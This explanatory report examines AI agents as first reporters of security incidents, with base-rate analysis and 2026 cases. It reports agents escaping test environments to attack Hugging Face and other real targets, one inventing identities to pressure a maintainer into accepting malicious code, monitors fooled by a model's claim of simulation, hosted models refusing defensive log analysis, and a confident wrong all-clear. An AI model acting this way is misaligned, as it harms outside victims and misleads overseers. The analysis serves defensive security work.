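# Can AI agents be trusted as first reporters of security incidents?

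## What does it mean for an AI agent to report a security incident first?

Organisations guard their computers partly by recording what those computers do and searching the records for signs of an attack. Since the 1980s, software has searched these records first, and human analysts have judged what it found. AI agents now do some of that judging. An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a log search or a command line, that repeatedly chooses a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rapid adoption of AI in security work to operational pressure and a worldwide shortage of nearly four million professionals.

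An agent is the first reporter of an incident when it is the first to tell a responsible human that one may be under way. An employee who notices something odd can also be the first reporter, as can a stranger who calls to complain that the company's server is attacking theirs. An agent that examines an attack and reports that all is well also affects what people do next, so that report needs as much scrutiny as an alarm would.

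### From a login to a declared incident

Suppose that at 03:12 on a Sunday someone signs in to a company accountant's account with the right password, from a country where the company has no staff. The login server writes one line to its log, recording the account, the time, the network address and that the sign-in succeeded. Lines like this, together with measurements from laptops, servers and network equipment, make up the company's telemetry. So far the sign-in is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and gives login attempts as its first example.

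An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a machine for malicious activity. Some look for signatures, the known patterns of past attacks, and the accountant's login matches none because the password was correct. Others compare activity with a model of what is normal, so a first login from a new country stands out. The log line also goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store that gathers logs from many sources and links related entries. Ten minutes after the login, the same account starts forwarding its mail to an outside address. A SIEM rule links the two entries and produces an alert, a notice that some activity matches a rule or looks unusual. The alert goes into a queue at the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors and responds to the organisation's alerts.

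Most alerts in that queue don't turn out to be incidents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many are "benign triggers", meaning that the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that environment. For example, the accountant may be on holiday and forwarding mail to a colleague at a partner firm. To test agents, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company telemetry and sampled 1,247 alerts. Of these, 433 were successful logins to a mail server, and none of those logins were part of the recorded attack.

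Triage means deciding whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that analysts with too many alerts can investigate only a limited number of them, and this shortage of analyst time is the main reason for giving the work to agents. If the triager escalates an alert by mistake, the more thorough investigation that follows may reveal the error, but a closed alert may get no further review.

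If the accountant is asleep at home, the investigators compare what they know with the organisation's criteria for an incident and, if it fits, declare one. Under the definition in US federal law, which Nelson and colleagues use, an incident actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or it breaks or imminently threatens to break the law or security policy. An incident can therefore exist before the thief has taken anything. Nelson and colleagues advise a preliminary review of every new incident report, to verify that an incident has occurred before anyone estimates its severity. They also recommend that detection technologies automatically report incidents "that they have confirmed". It is fairly clear what a fixed rule has confirmed, namely that the pattern occurred, but much less clear what a language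 model has confirmed.

### Watcher, worker and party

An agent can make such a report from three positions, which differ in what the agent sees and what it may have at stake.

A watcher is an agent whose job is to read telemetry. What it detects becomes a report only when it reaches a person who can act. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a watcher at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets and uses language models to triage its security telemetry. In July 2026, correlating the resulting signals flagged an intrusion into its production systems. One of the company's repairs afterwards was to make sure that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

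A worker comes upon an incident while doing another task. On 24 March 2026 an engineer at FutureSearch restarted a laptop that some 11,000 Python processes had severely slowed, then asked the coding agent Claude Code what had happened. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* is the transcript. The request looked like ordinary troubleshooting. Twenty-seven minutes into the investigation, the agent identified malware in a new release of litellm, a package that many AI developers use, and it could find no public report of the problem. The agent was the first to identify the attack, but only after the engineer had noticed the symptoms and kept pushing for a better explanation.

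A party is an agent whose own actions are the incident. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. An agent that is a party has the closest view of the events, but in reporting them it is also describing its own conduct.

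An agent's position depends on the task, not on the model. Claude was the worker at FutureSearch, the party in Anthropic's tests, and the watcher when Anthropic looked for further cases, where it reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated first pass had flagged out of roughly 481 million. An agent can also be mistaken about its position. At FutureSearch, Claude was a witness to an attack but believed it was the party to a harmless accident. In a second account, FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, the engineer recalls that Claude was "adamant that this was its own doing".

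### The four parts of a report

That mistaken explanation was part of the agent's first answer in the transcript. Like most incident reports, the answer contains observations (what the agent found), an inference (what the findings mean), a verdict (whether this is an incident) and a recommended action. *CORTEX* (2025), a triage system made up of several cooperating agents, has a similar structure. Some agents gather evidence by querying company tools, and another combines the results, decides the verdict and proposes follow-ups.

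An agent's observations can be accurate and still be irrelevant or incomplete, as the specimen shows. The agent listed processes by number, age and parent, which it had read from real system records. But those records were from the wrong shutdown, at 01:36 that night, whereas the laptop had frozen shortly before 11:09. The agent also reported finding no persistence mechanism, meaning nothing that would let malware survive a restart. It later found an empty file that the malware had created for that purpose at 11:07, before the engineer's restart interrupted the installation.

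The agent also drew a faulty inference from the encoded commands that the suspicious processes were running. It explained that Claude Code itself encodes commands this way to avoid formatting problems. The encoding was consistent with both ordinary tool use and an attack, but the agent treated it as evidence of ordinary use.

From there it reached the verdict that the pattern "is not malware", although the surrounding text was more cautious, under a heading about what had "likely" happened. A verdict depends on a threshold as well as evidence, so it can be wrong even when the inference is sound. For example, an agent might conclude that somebody has probably stolen the accountant's password and still close the alert as low priority. *CORTEX* makes its threshold explicit by treating a case as actionable if any one of its investigating workflows escalates, whereas a majority vote over the same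 evidence could close the case.

The agent recommended limiting the number of processes the laptop could run, which would have left the malware in place and probably reduced the only symptom that had revealed it. Recommended actions can also fail when the diagnosis is correct. When the agent did identify the malware, it listed eight immediate steps, most of them about replacing stolen credentials, but none dealt with the helper program in the engineer's code editor that had fetched the package. The engineer later reopened the editor and set off the malware again. Earlier, when it wrongly blamed an editor update, the agent had suggested removing that same program as one way to stop the helper's repeated connection errors.

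### Four outcomes

If one looks only at the verdict, a report on the accountant's login can turn out in four ways.

| | The login belongs to an attack | The login is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent reports an attack** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **The agent reports that all is well, or closes the alert** | Miss | True all-clear |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the agent reports as attacks. The miss rate is the share of real attacks that it reports as harmless or doesn't report at all. The chance that a particular report is right depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of examined events that are part of an attack.

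The share of alerts an agent misses can be a poor measure of how well it reports incidents. The sample that Tsegai and colleagues drew contains 225 attack-related alerts, all from one campaign, and 187 of them came from a single rule about web-server errors. An agent could close most of those 187 and still report the campaign in good time. Only two alerts concerned privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains greater powers over a machine. An agent that closed just those two would have a miss rate below 1% but would have overlooked arguably the most serious activity in the recording.

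### Errors, fabrications and silence

The agent at FutureSearch misread real evidence. According to the transcript, it had run 37 shell commands before giving its first answer. An agent that had run none could have written the same sentence about finding no suspicious launch jobs, and a reader could not have told the difference. That second report would be fabricated, because it would cite checks the agent never made. Someone who suspects a misreading should look at the evidence again, but someone who suspects a fabrication must first find out whether the evidence exists. The record of the agent's commands is more useful for that than its prose.

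A language model can make up a plausible account of a check without anything like a plan to deceive, so calling a report fabricated implies nothing about intent. It is also hard to establish what a model "honestly believed." Anthropic first said of its incidents that the models had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. Comparing the report with the record avoids the need to establish what the model believed.

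Silence from an agent is more ambiguous than an all-clear, which is an explicit statement, or a closed alert, indicating that nothing is wrong. If an agent has sent no message about the accountant's account, it may have looked and found nothing, but it may also have crashed or never received the log. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the protective systems themselves for tampering and failure. Safety filters can also cause silence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. A person who saw such a refusal would not mistake it for an all-clear, but an automated pipeline that records only alarms would record nothing, just as it would if there were no incident.

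The same problem arises on a smaller scale within an investigation. As Tsegai and colleagues point out, an empty search result shows only that that search found nothing. At one stage the FutureSearch agent handled this well by telling the engineer that it had "hit a wall" because the forced power-off had left no diagnostic record of the crash. An agent that can only choose "close" or "escalate" during triage cannot give that answer.

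### How an agent differs from a classic detector

Security teams have decades of experience with unreliable detectors, and much of it applies to AI agents. But a classic detector applies fixed rules or thresholds to data streams that people chose in advance. Lazer and colleagues contrast this with agentic monitoring, in which the system keeps context from one event to the next, widens its search to related users and machines, and fetches more logs when something looks wrong. After the accountant's login, a rule can show only that its conditions were met. An agent can look up her travel bookings, if it has access to them. It can also make the mistake of not checking them, and the evidence it presents will not show that omission.

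The agent also explains its reasoning in free text. Tsegai and colleagues regard this as the main attraction of language models for triage, because an analyst can inspect the reasoning and overrule it. But a wrong explanation can be just as fluent as a correct one. The FutureSearch agent's first explanation was specific and technically literate, but wrong.

What an agent has already read affects how it interprets what it reads next. Anthropic showed this with Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of its four incidents. Separate copies of the model, shown outputs from that incident one at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The effect can pass from one agent to another. When Anthropic tested a set of newer monitors on the same transcript, they accepted the model's written reasoning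 that the environment was simulated and missed the attack. In a SOC, some of the text an agent reads may come from the intruder, who has good reason to make it reassuring.

Finally, an agent may have contributed to the events it reports. Unlike an intrusion detection system, an agent with credentials and a command line has its own actions to describe.

### Trust as a reason to act

Trusting an incident report is best understood as having enough reason to take a particular action on it, rather than as a judgment of the reporter's character. An operator can therefore trust the same report enough for one action but not for another. If an agent reports that an intruder is using the accountant's account, calling her takes so little effort that it is worth doing even on thin evidence. Suspending the account may lose her a morning's work. Shutting down the payment system could stop the whole company,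 so a sensible operator would want much more evidence than the agent's report. Closing an alert is also an action, so the operator needs enough reason to trust a report that nothing is wrong.

The engineer at FutureSearch made distinctions of this kind under pressure. After the agent had identified the malware, it checked the company's Kubernetes cluster, the system that runs its software across many machines, and reported it clean. That report justified leaving the cluster running, but not keeping its old credentials, which the malware had tried to read and which the agent itself advised replacing. Before writing to the security team at PyPI, the public repository that was distributing the package, the engineer had the agent download a fresh copy into an isolated container and confirm that the malicious file was there. The agent had already deleted the copies on the laptop based on its own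 analysis, but the engineer wanted another check before accusing a widely used package, to avoid blaming the wrong one.

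## Which incidents have agents caught first, and which did they miss?

In the cases that companies and governments published in 2026, an AI agent gave the first warning during one major intrusion, at Hugging Face in July. Agents helped uncover several others, but only after a person had noticed a symptom or the attack had ended. In another case an ordinary network monitor gave the warning, and one break-in by an AI model went undiscovered for about seven months.

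### The catch at Hugging Face

The intruders at Hugging Face were themselves AI agents. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. According to the extract in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

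Many of the early actions took place on other organisations' machines. OpenAI's agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July, according to the company's technical report on the incident. By the end of the weekend they had run code on dozens of production machines and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to be connected with the benchmark and a similar one.

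The signals that exposed the attack were hard for Hugging Face's language-model triage to correlate because most of what the attacking agents tried failed. In passages of the timeline quoted on Hacker News, the company describes thousands of weak signals spread over several systems, with the successful path hidden among the failures.

It is less clear how soon the warning reached a person. Hugging Face gave no time for the first signal in its disclosure of Thursday 16 July, and wrote only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents had full control of a production machine by 19:53 on the Saturday, and their last recorded action came more than 42 hours later, on the Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. About 5,000 of the 17,600 actions took place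 on the Sunday and Monday.

Two summaries of Hugging Face's timeline differ on what went wrong in those hours. According to TryHackMe's *The Agent That Went Rogue*, a training exercise based on the incident, the pipeline correlated the signals but didn't raise the alert's criticality or page the on-call team. noze writes that the signals weren't correlated while the attack was running. If TryHackMe is right, detection worked well and the main fault was in alerting, which Hugging Face's new paging rule addresses. Faster paging would have helped much less if noze is right, because there was no severe alert to send. The disclosure fits TryHackMe's version somewhat better because it credits correlation with the catch, but it doesn't establish when the correlation happened.

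### Rebuilding the attack, and the models that refused

After the alarm, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's telemetry. While stopping the intrusion, its team retrieved some of the attackers' logs from an external machine the attackers had used as a base, and matched them with the platform's records. The attackers had split up, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that analysts found after reproducing the encryption key. An agent with only the plain search could have reported its findings accurately and still missed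 most of the stolen secrets.

Evidence from OpenAI later supported part of the reconstruction. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The match linked the two companies' investigations and showed that Hugging Face had correctly identified at least some of the theft.

Hosted models had refused much of this work. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Hugging Face identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

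These refusals came after the alarm, so they delayed the investigation, not the detection. A triage agent built on the same models could fail earlier, because during a real intrusion its logs would fill with attack commands and other material that triggers refusals. A team that had tested the agent only in quiet weeks would have missed the problem, since the logs would have contained few attack commands and the agent would have worked normally. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

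### Warnings that came from other monitors

OpenAI had received warnings about its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic probe for open network services, inside the company's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. They found the agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as an improvised message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

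On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the store, another alert led responders to evidence that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, closed several routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert the day before. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

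The June alert was a true alarm. The responders correctly identified its source but underestimated its significance. A language model might have explained the danger better than the monitoring tool did, but it might also have reported the same facts and got the same response.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, spread across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept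 it.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of the 43 runs that used it, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The one-fifth figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts, files and instructions on GitHub, where the project's code was kept, and later agents found and used them.

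The activity began on 25 July, and AISI learned of it on the morning of the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions, so the monitor detected a by-product of the attack. Without those restrictions, AISI might well have discovered the attack later.

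People outside AISI had also become suspicious. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who thought it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment to check. AISI mentions no warning from either. The agent used invented identities, so the two would have had little reason to contact a British government institute.

AISI's account doesn't mention any agent telling the testers either, although one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents. The case shows little about how well a watcher would have performed, because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. The evidence was in the agents' transcripts, and AISI later reviewed the full set using automated scanning and expert reading. It now plans to monitor its tests live.

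### Searching old transcripts

An agent can also be the first to find an incident long after it has ended. Anthropic (2026) ran an agentic search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It chose this method because of the number of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search led Anthropic to the three break-ins it announced on 30 July.

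The search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The search seems to have missed this break-in because its coverage was incomplete, not because an agent read the transcript and judged it harmless. The search had found three incidents, but it would have been wrong to conclude that only three had occurred.

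Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed just under 2% of the transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a fairly weak test of the search. If the search had a 30% chance of missing each incident, independently of the others, it would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

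Checking a random sample by hand would not help much either. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. Even if the search had missed another seven, people reading 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts would almost certainly find nothing. A more informative test would be to plant realistic examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

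Anthropic found all four incidents through its own searches. It says it has notified every affected party, but some may already have known they had been attacked, so we can't tell from the number of notices how many victims had noticed nothing. In the most serious case, 15 systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

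Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two, and the cyber classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three. These results suggest that better monitoring is possible, but they cover only attacks that Anthropic had already found. They don't show how well the same safeguards would work on an attack that its searches had missed.

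### Who noticed the LiteLLM attack?

In the LiteLLM case, an engineer at FutureSearch noticed the first symptom before the agent did and also supplied the decisive clue. Willison (2026) names the engineer as Callum McMahon in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*.

McMahon typed the first few characters of the encoded command into Claude Code from a phone photo of the screen. The agent decoded them and took the result as further support for its harmless explanation. Later, according to the transcript published by FutureSearch, a background search of the installed software for the encoded text finished, and the agent announced that the litellm package contained malware. McMahon thinks engineers no longer need specialist knowledge of system logs and package caches to carry out this kind of investigation, but that it took "healthy skepticism" on his part to get Claude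 to look for malice.

The agent probably saved time. McMahon wrote to PyPI's security team little more than an hour after the poisoned release appeared there. Human researchers found the same attack separately. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), they started from a brief message that hinted at a popular code repository. One of them, Rami McCarthy, worked out that the repository was litellm and published a detailed analysis within hours. The attack would therefore probably have become public soon even if McMahon had accepted the agent's first answer.

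McMahon's discovery also depended on a mistake by the attackers. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it started Python itself, so each copy launched another until the machine froze. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) argues that nobody would have noticed the attack if the attackers had written better code, which is probably too strong given the other researchers' work. But without the mistake, McMahon's laptop would have shown no symptoms, and he would have had no reason to ask the agent anything.

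### Why published cases give no success rate

Calculating how often agents catch attacks requires knowing how many they had the chance to catch. Published cases don't give a reliable estimate of that number, because catches and misses aren't equally likely to become public.

Suppose agents face 100 attacks, catch 20 and miss 80. If companies publish half of the catches and one in twenty of the misses, the public will hear of 10 catches and 4 misses, and agents will appear to have caught 71% of the attacks instead of 20%. Nobody knows the actual publication rates, and they could also make agents look worse than they are, for example if journalists pay more attention to embarrassing failures.

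A miss can become public only if something else reveals the attack, so the record excludes attacks that nobody has noticed. AISI's incident is known because an agent used Tor, and Anthropic's January incident because the company was preparing files for an outside reviewer. Some known activity may also be missing from the record. Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

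Companies have even less reason to publish false alarms. Hugging Face's disclosure describes one successful detection, but not how many false alarms the same pipeline had raised or real attacks it had dismissed. A pipeline that flagged every alert would also have caught this intrusion, but its reports would have been useless.

False all-clears are also rare in the public record. FutureSearch published the one that Claude Code gave McMahon, but only as part of a story about a successful discovery. If McMahon had believed the agent, he would have thought he had solved a software fault and would have had no reason to publish the conversation.

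Estimating either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate requires a set of events in which the attack events are already known. The recorded telemetry that Tsegai and colleagues used is such a set, but it covers only one campaign.

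## When attacks are rare, how much does an alarm or an all-clear tell you?

Suppose an operator knows that its agent catches 97% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1.2% of harmless alerts. These are roughly the rates that Tsegai and colleagues measured for their best triage system, running on GPT-4.1. The agent reports that an intruder is using the accountant's account. Even with error rates this low, the chance that the report is right is only about 0.8% if one alert in 10,000 comes from a real attack.

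### Counting the alarms

In a million alerts, 100 come from attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The agent reports 97 of the attacks. It also reports 1.2% of the harmless alerts, which makes 11,999 false alarms. Of its 12,096 alarms, 97, or 0.8%, are true. Most of the alarms are false, despite the low false-alarm rate, because there are almost 10,000 times as many harmless alerts as alerts from attacks.

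Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates. Let b be the base rate, c the catch rate (one minus the miss rate) and f the false-alarm rate. Then:

Chance that an alarm is true = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The top line is the share of all alerts that are real and raise an alarm. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless and raise one anyway. The formula for all-clears has the same form:

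Chance that an all-clear is true = (1 − b)(1 − f) / ((1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c))

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by c/f, which is about 81 for this agent. The odds were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, so they are about 81 to 9,999 after it. The alarm is strong evidence, but an attack is still unlikely because the odds were so long before it. A second source can multiply the odds again if its errors are independent of the agent's.

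An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. An analyst who opened alerts at random would read about 10,000 for each real one, but only about 125 if she read just those the agent had reported. Each reported alert therefore has about a 0.8% chance of being a real intrusion, which is high enough to justify phoning the accountant.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters most

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to the detectors of the 1990s. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers wrote a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records belonged to attacks.

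If a detector flagged all 20 and also one harmless record in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms, and two alarms in three would be true. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, which sounds excellent for most kinds of test, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 2% of its alarms would then be true, making it nearly useless.

The catch rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. When Axelsson lowered the catch rate from 100% to 70% and kept the stricter false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that were true fell only from about 67% to 58%. If the agent in the running example caught every attack, the chance that one of its alarms was true would rise from 0.80% to 0.83%, whereas halving its false alarms would raise it to 1.6%. As a rule of thumb, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the false-alarm rate is below the base rate times the catch rate.

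Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his figures for the number of intrusions were subjective. Different figures would change the exact requirement, but the false-alarm rate would still be the main constraint at any site where attacks are rare.

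### The base rate depends on what the agent reads

Axelsson's detector examined every record, but a SOC agent usually starts from alerts that rules have already flagged as suspicious, so the base rate of attacks is higher.

Suppose a rule at Axelsson's site examines the million records in 100,000 groups of ten. It flags both attacks and one in 1,000 of the harmless groups. The queue holds about 102 alerts, two of them real, which is a base rate of nearly 2%. If the agent from the running example triages this queue, it will on average report 1.94 attacks and 1.2 harmless alerts, so about 62% of its alarms will be true. The rule and the agent each have a false-alarm rate far above one in 100,000, but their combined rate is close to that.

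This calculation assumes that the agent can reject 98.8% of the harmless alerts the rule picks out. These alerts look more like attacks than ordinary activity does, so an operator shouldn't use a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary logs. The agent also never sees an attack that triggers no rule. If the rules catch only half of all attacks, the two together will miss more than half, even though the agent misses only 3% of the attacks it sees.

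Good measurements of the base rate are scarce. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) observed that earlier research had mostly studied excessive alerts through user studies, with little quantitative work. One of those user studies, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), shows how much the rate can vary. It surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs. One reported that one in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another that 50 in every 200 were legitimate. The same agent's alarms would be right about 45% of the time in the first person's SOC and 96% of the time in the second's.

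The table gives the results for several base rates, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2% throughout. The last column is for a much worse agent that misses 40% of attacks.

| Share of alerts that are real | Alarm is true (agent misses 3%) | All-clear is true (agent misses 3%) | All-clear is true (agent misses 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 96% | 99.0% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 99.97% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% | 99.997% | 99.96% |
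| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 99.9997% | 99.996% |

Attacks tend to be common in published tests, as in the top rows of the table. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) tested language models on suspected malware, and half the files were malicious. The paper warns that if malware were rarer, a much smaller share of the files the models escalated would be malware. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, and about 95% of their best system's alarms were true. With the same error rates but only one real attack in 10,000 alerts, 0.8% of its alarms would be true, as in the running example. Operators should therefore take the error rates from a published test and use their own base rate to recalculate how often alarms and all-clears would be correct.

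Even within one SOC, different kinds of alerts have different base rates. A successful login alone is almost always harmless, but a login from a new country followed by mail forwarding is more often part of an attack. The rate also changes over time. On the day the poisoned litellm release became public, an alert about that release on a company laptop was much more likely to be real than a typical alert. The operator should use the rate for the most similar group of alerts that is large enough to measure.

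### An agent can miss many attacks and still look reliable

When one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, the running example's agent gives 987,904 all-clears per million alerts, and three of them are wrong. An agent that misses 40% of attacks gives 40 wrong all-clears, but more than 99.99% of its all-clears are right. A program that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time. A buyer would therefore learn almost nothing about an agent from a vendor's claim that 99.99% of the alerts it closed were harmless.

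Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. It did not worry him, because an all-clear at his imagined site was almost certain to be right whatever the catch rate. That is true of any single all-clear, but an operator responsible for the whole queue also cares whether 3 attacks get through or 40.

The all-clears differ more in how much they reduce the estimated chance of an attack. An all-clear from the better agent reduces it from one in 10,000 to about one in 329,000. One from the worse agent reduces it only to about one in 25,000, so most of the confidence that there was no attack comes from the rarity of attacks.

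This matters most when people already have reason to suspect an attack. Suppose responders have found malware on a laptop and think there is an even chance that it has spread to a server. If the better agent inspects the server and reports it clean, the chance of infection falls from 50% to about 3%, compared with about 29% if the worse agent makes the same report. An agent whose all-clears were almost always right in quiet months could therefore be unreliable during an incident.

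Overall accuracy can hide misses too. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 35 alerts, five of them real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 89% correctly and GPT-5 97%, but closing every alert would have scored 86% while missing all five attacks. Each model caught four of the five, and GPT-5 scored higher only because Claude raised three false alarms.

People who work with these tools also find misses hard to judge. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. When asked whether the tools frequently failed to detect events, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts probably find misses harder to judge because they have to deal with false alarms but seldom learn about misses.

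### What does "99% false positives" mean?

Alahmadi and colleagues also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The study's title comes from a single remark by one of them, a lead analyst at a British security provider, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Other interviewees also complained about the volume, but nobody had counted the false positives.

The analyst's 99% is the share of alarms that turned out not to be attacks. It is easily confused with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. At Axelsson's site, if a detector caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, 98% of its alarms would still be false.

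Some alarms come from faulty rules, but the remark does not mean that 99% of them do. One interviewee had a customer that sold a drop table, a kind of folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. The rule looked for the words without checking their context, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

Other alarms are benign triggers, which come from rules that work as intended. The same interviewee described a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java. The rule was always right, but many companies knowingly kept old versions, so it produced a large number of alarms that nobody would act on. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers account for most of what analysts call false positives. Their interviews support this, but it remains an impression.

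The two problems need different remedies. If the rule is faulty, someone should rewrite it rather than pay for an agent to handle its alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause much more work if they match indirect signs of an attack, repeat the same alert without limit or don't distinguish successful actions from failed ones. Broad rules also cause more work, but they may catch more attacks. When a SOC applied the paper's design principles, its workload fell and it kept its coverage. Better rules also make the agent's alarms more believable. For example, removing half of the harmless alerts and none of the real ones doubles the odds that a remaining alert is real.

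To recognize a benign trigger, the agent needs information that isn't in the alert. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden surge of ICMP traffic, which network devices use for diagnostic messages. The networking team couldn't explain it. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. An agent with every network log but no record of the installation might well have reported an attack. That report would have been a false alarm, even though a rule that flagged the traffic as unusual would have been correct.

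The base rate also depends on whether the operator counts failed attacks. A stranger who tries a thousand wrong passwords is hostile but may have done no harm. Counting such attempts as real attacks raises the base rate, and more of the agent's alarms then count as true even though the agent hasn't changed. The operator should decide how to classify failed attacks before comparing agents or reporting a success rate.

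### Unusual activity is mostly harmless

Many detectors, and many agents, treat the unusual as suspicious. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined this approach in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) and asked why researchers had published so many machine-learning detectors while operators used so few. Part of their answer was a "semantic gap". A detector can find that activity differs from what it has seen before, but an operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Legitimate network use constantly produces new patterns, and organisations differ in what they consider acceptable.

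The accountant's first login from a new country is unusual for her, but her company sees such logins routinely. Suppose it sees 50 a month, and a thief makes one of them every two years. Then one such login in 1,200 is hostile.

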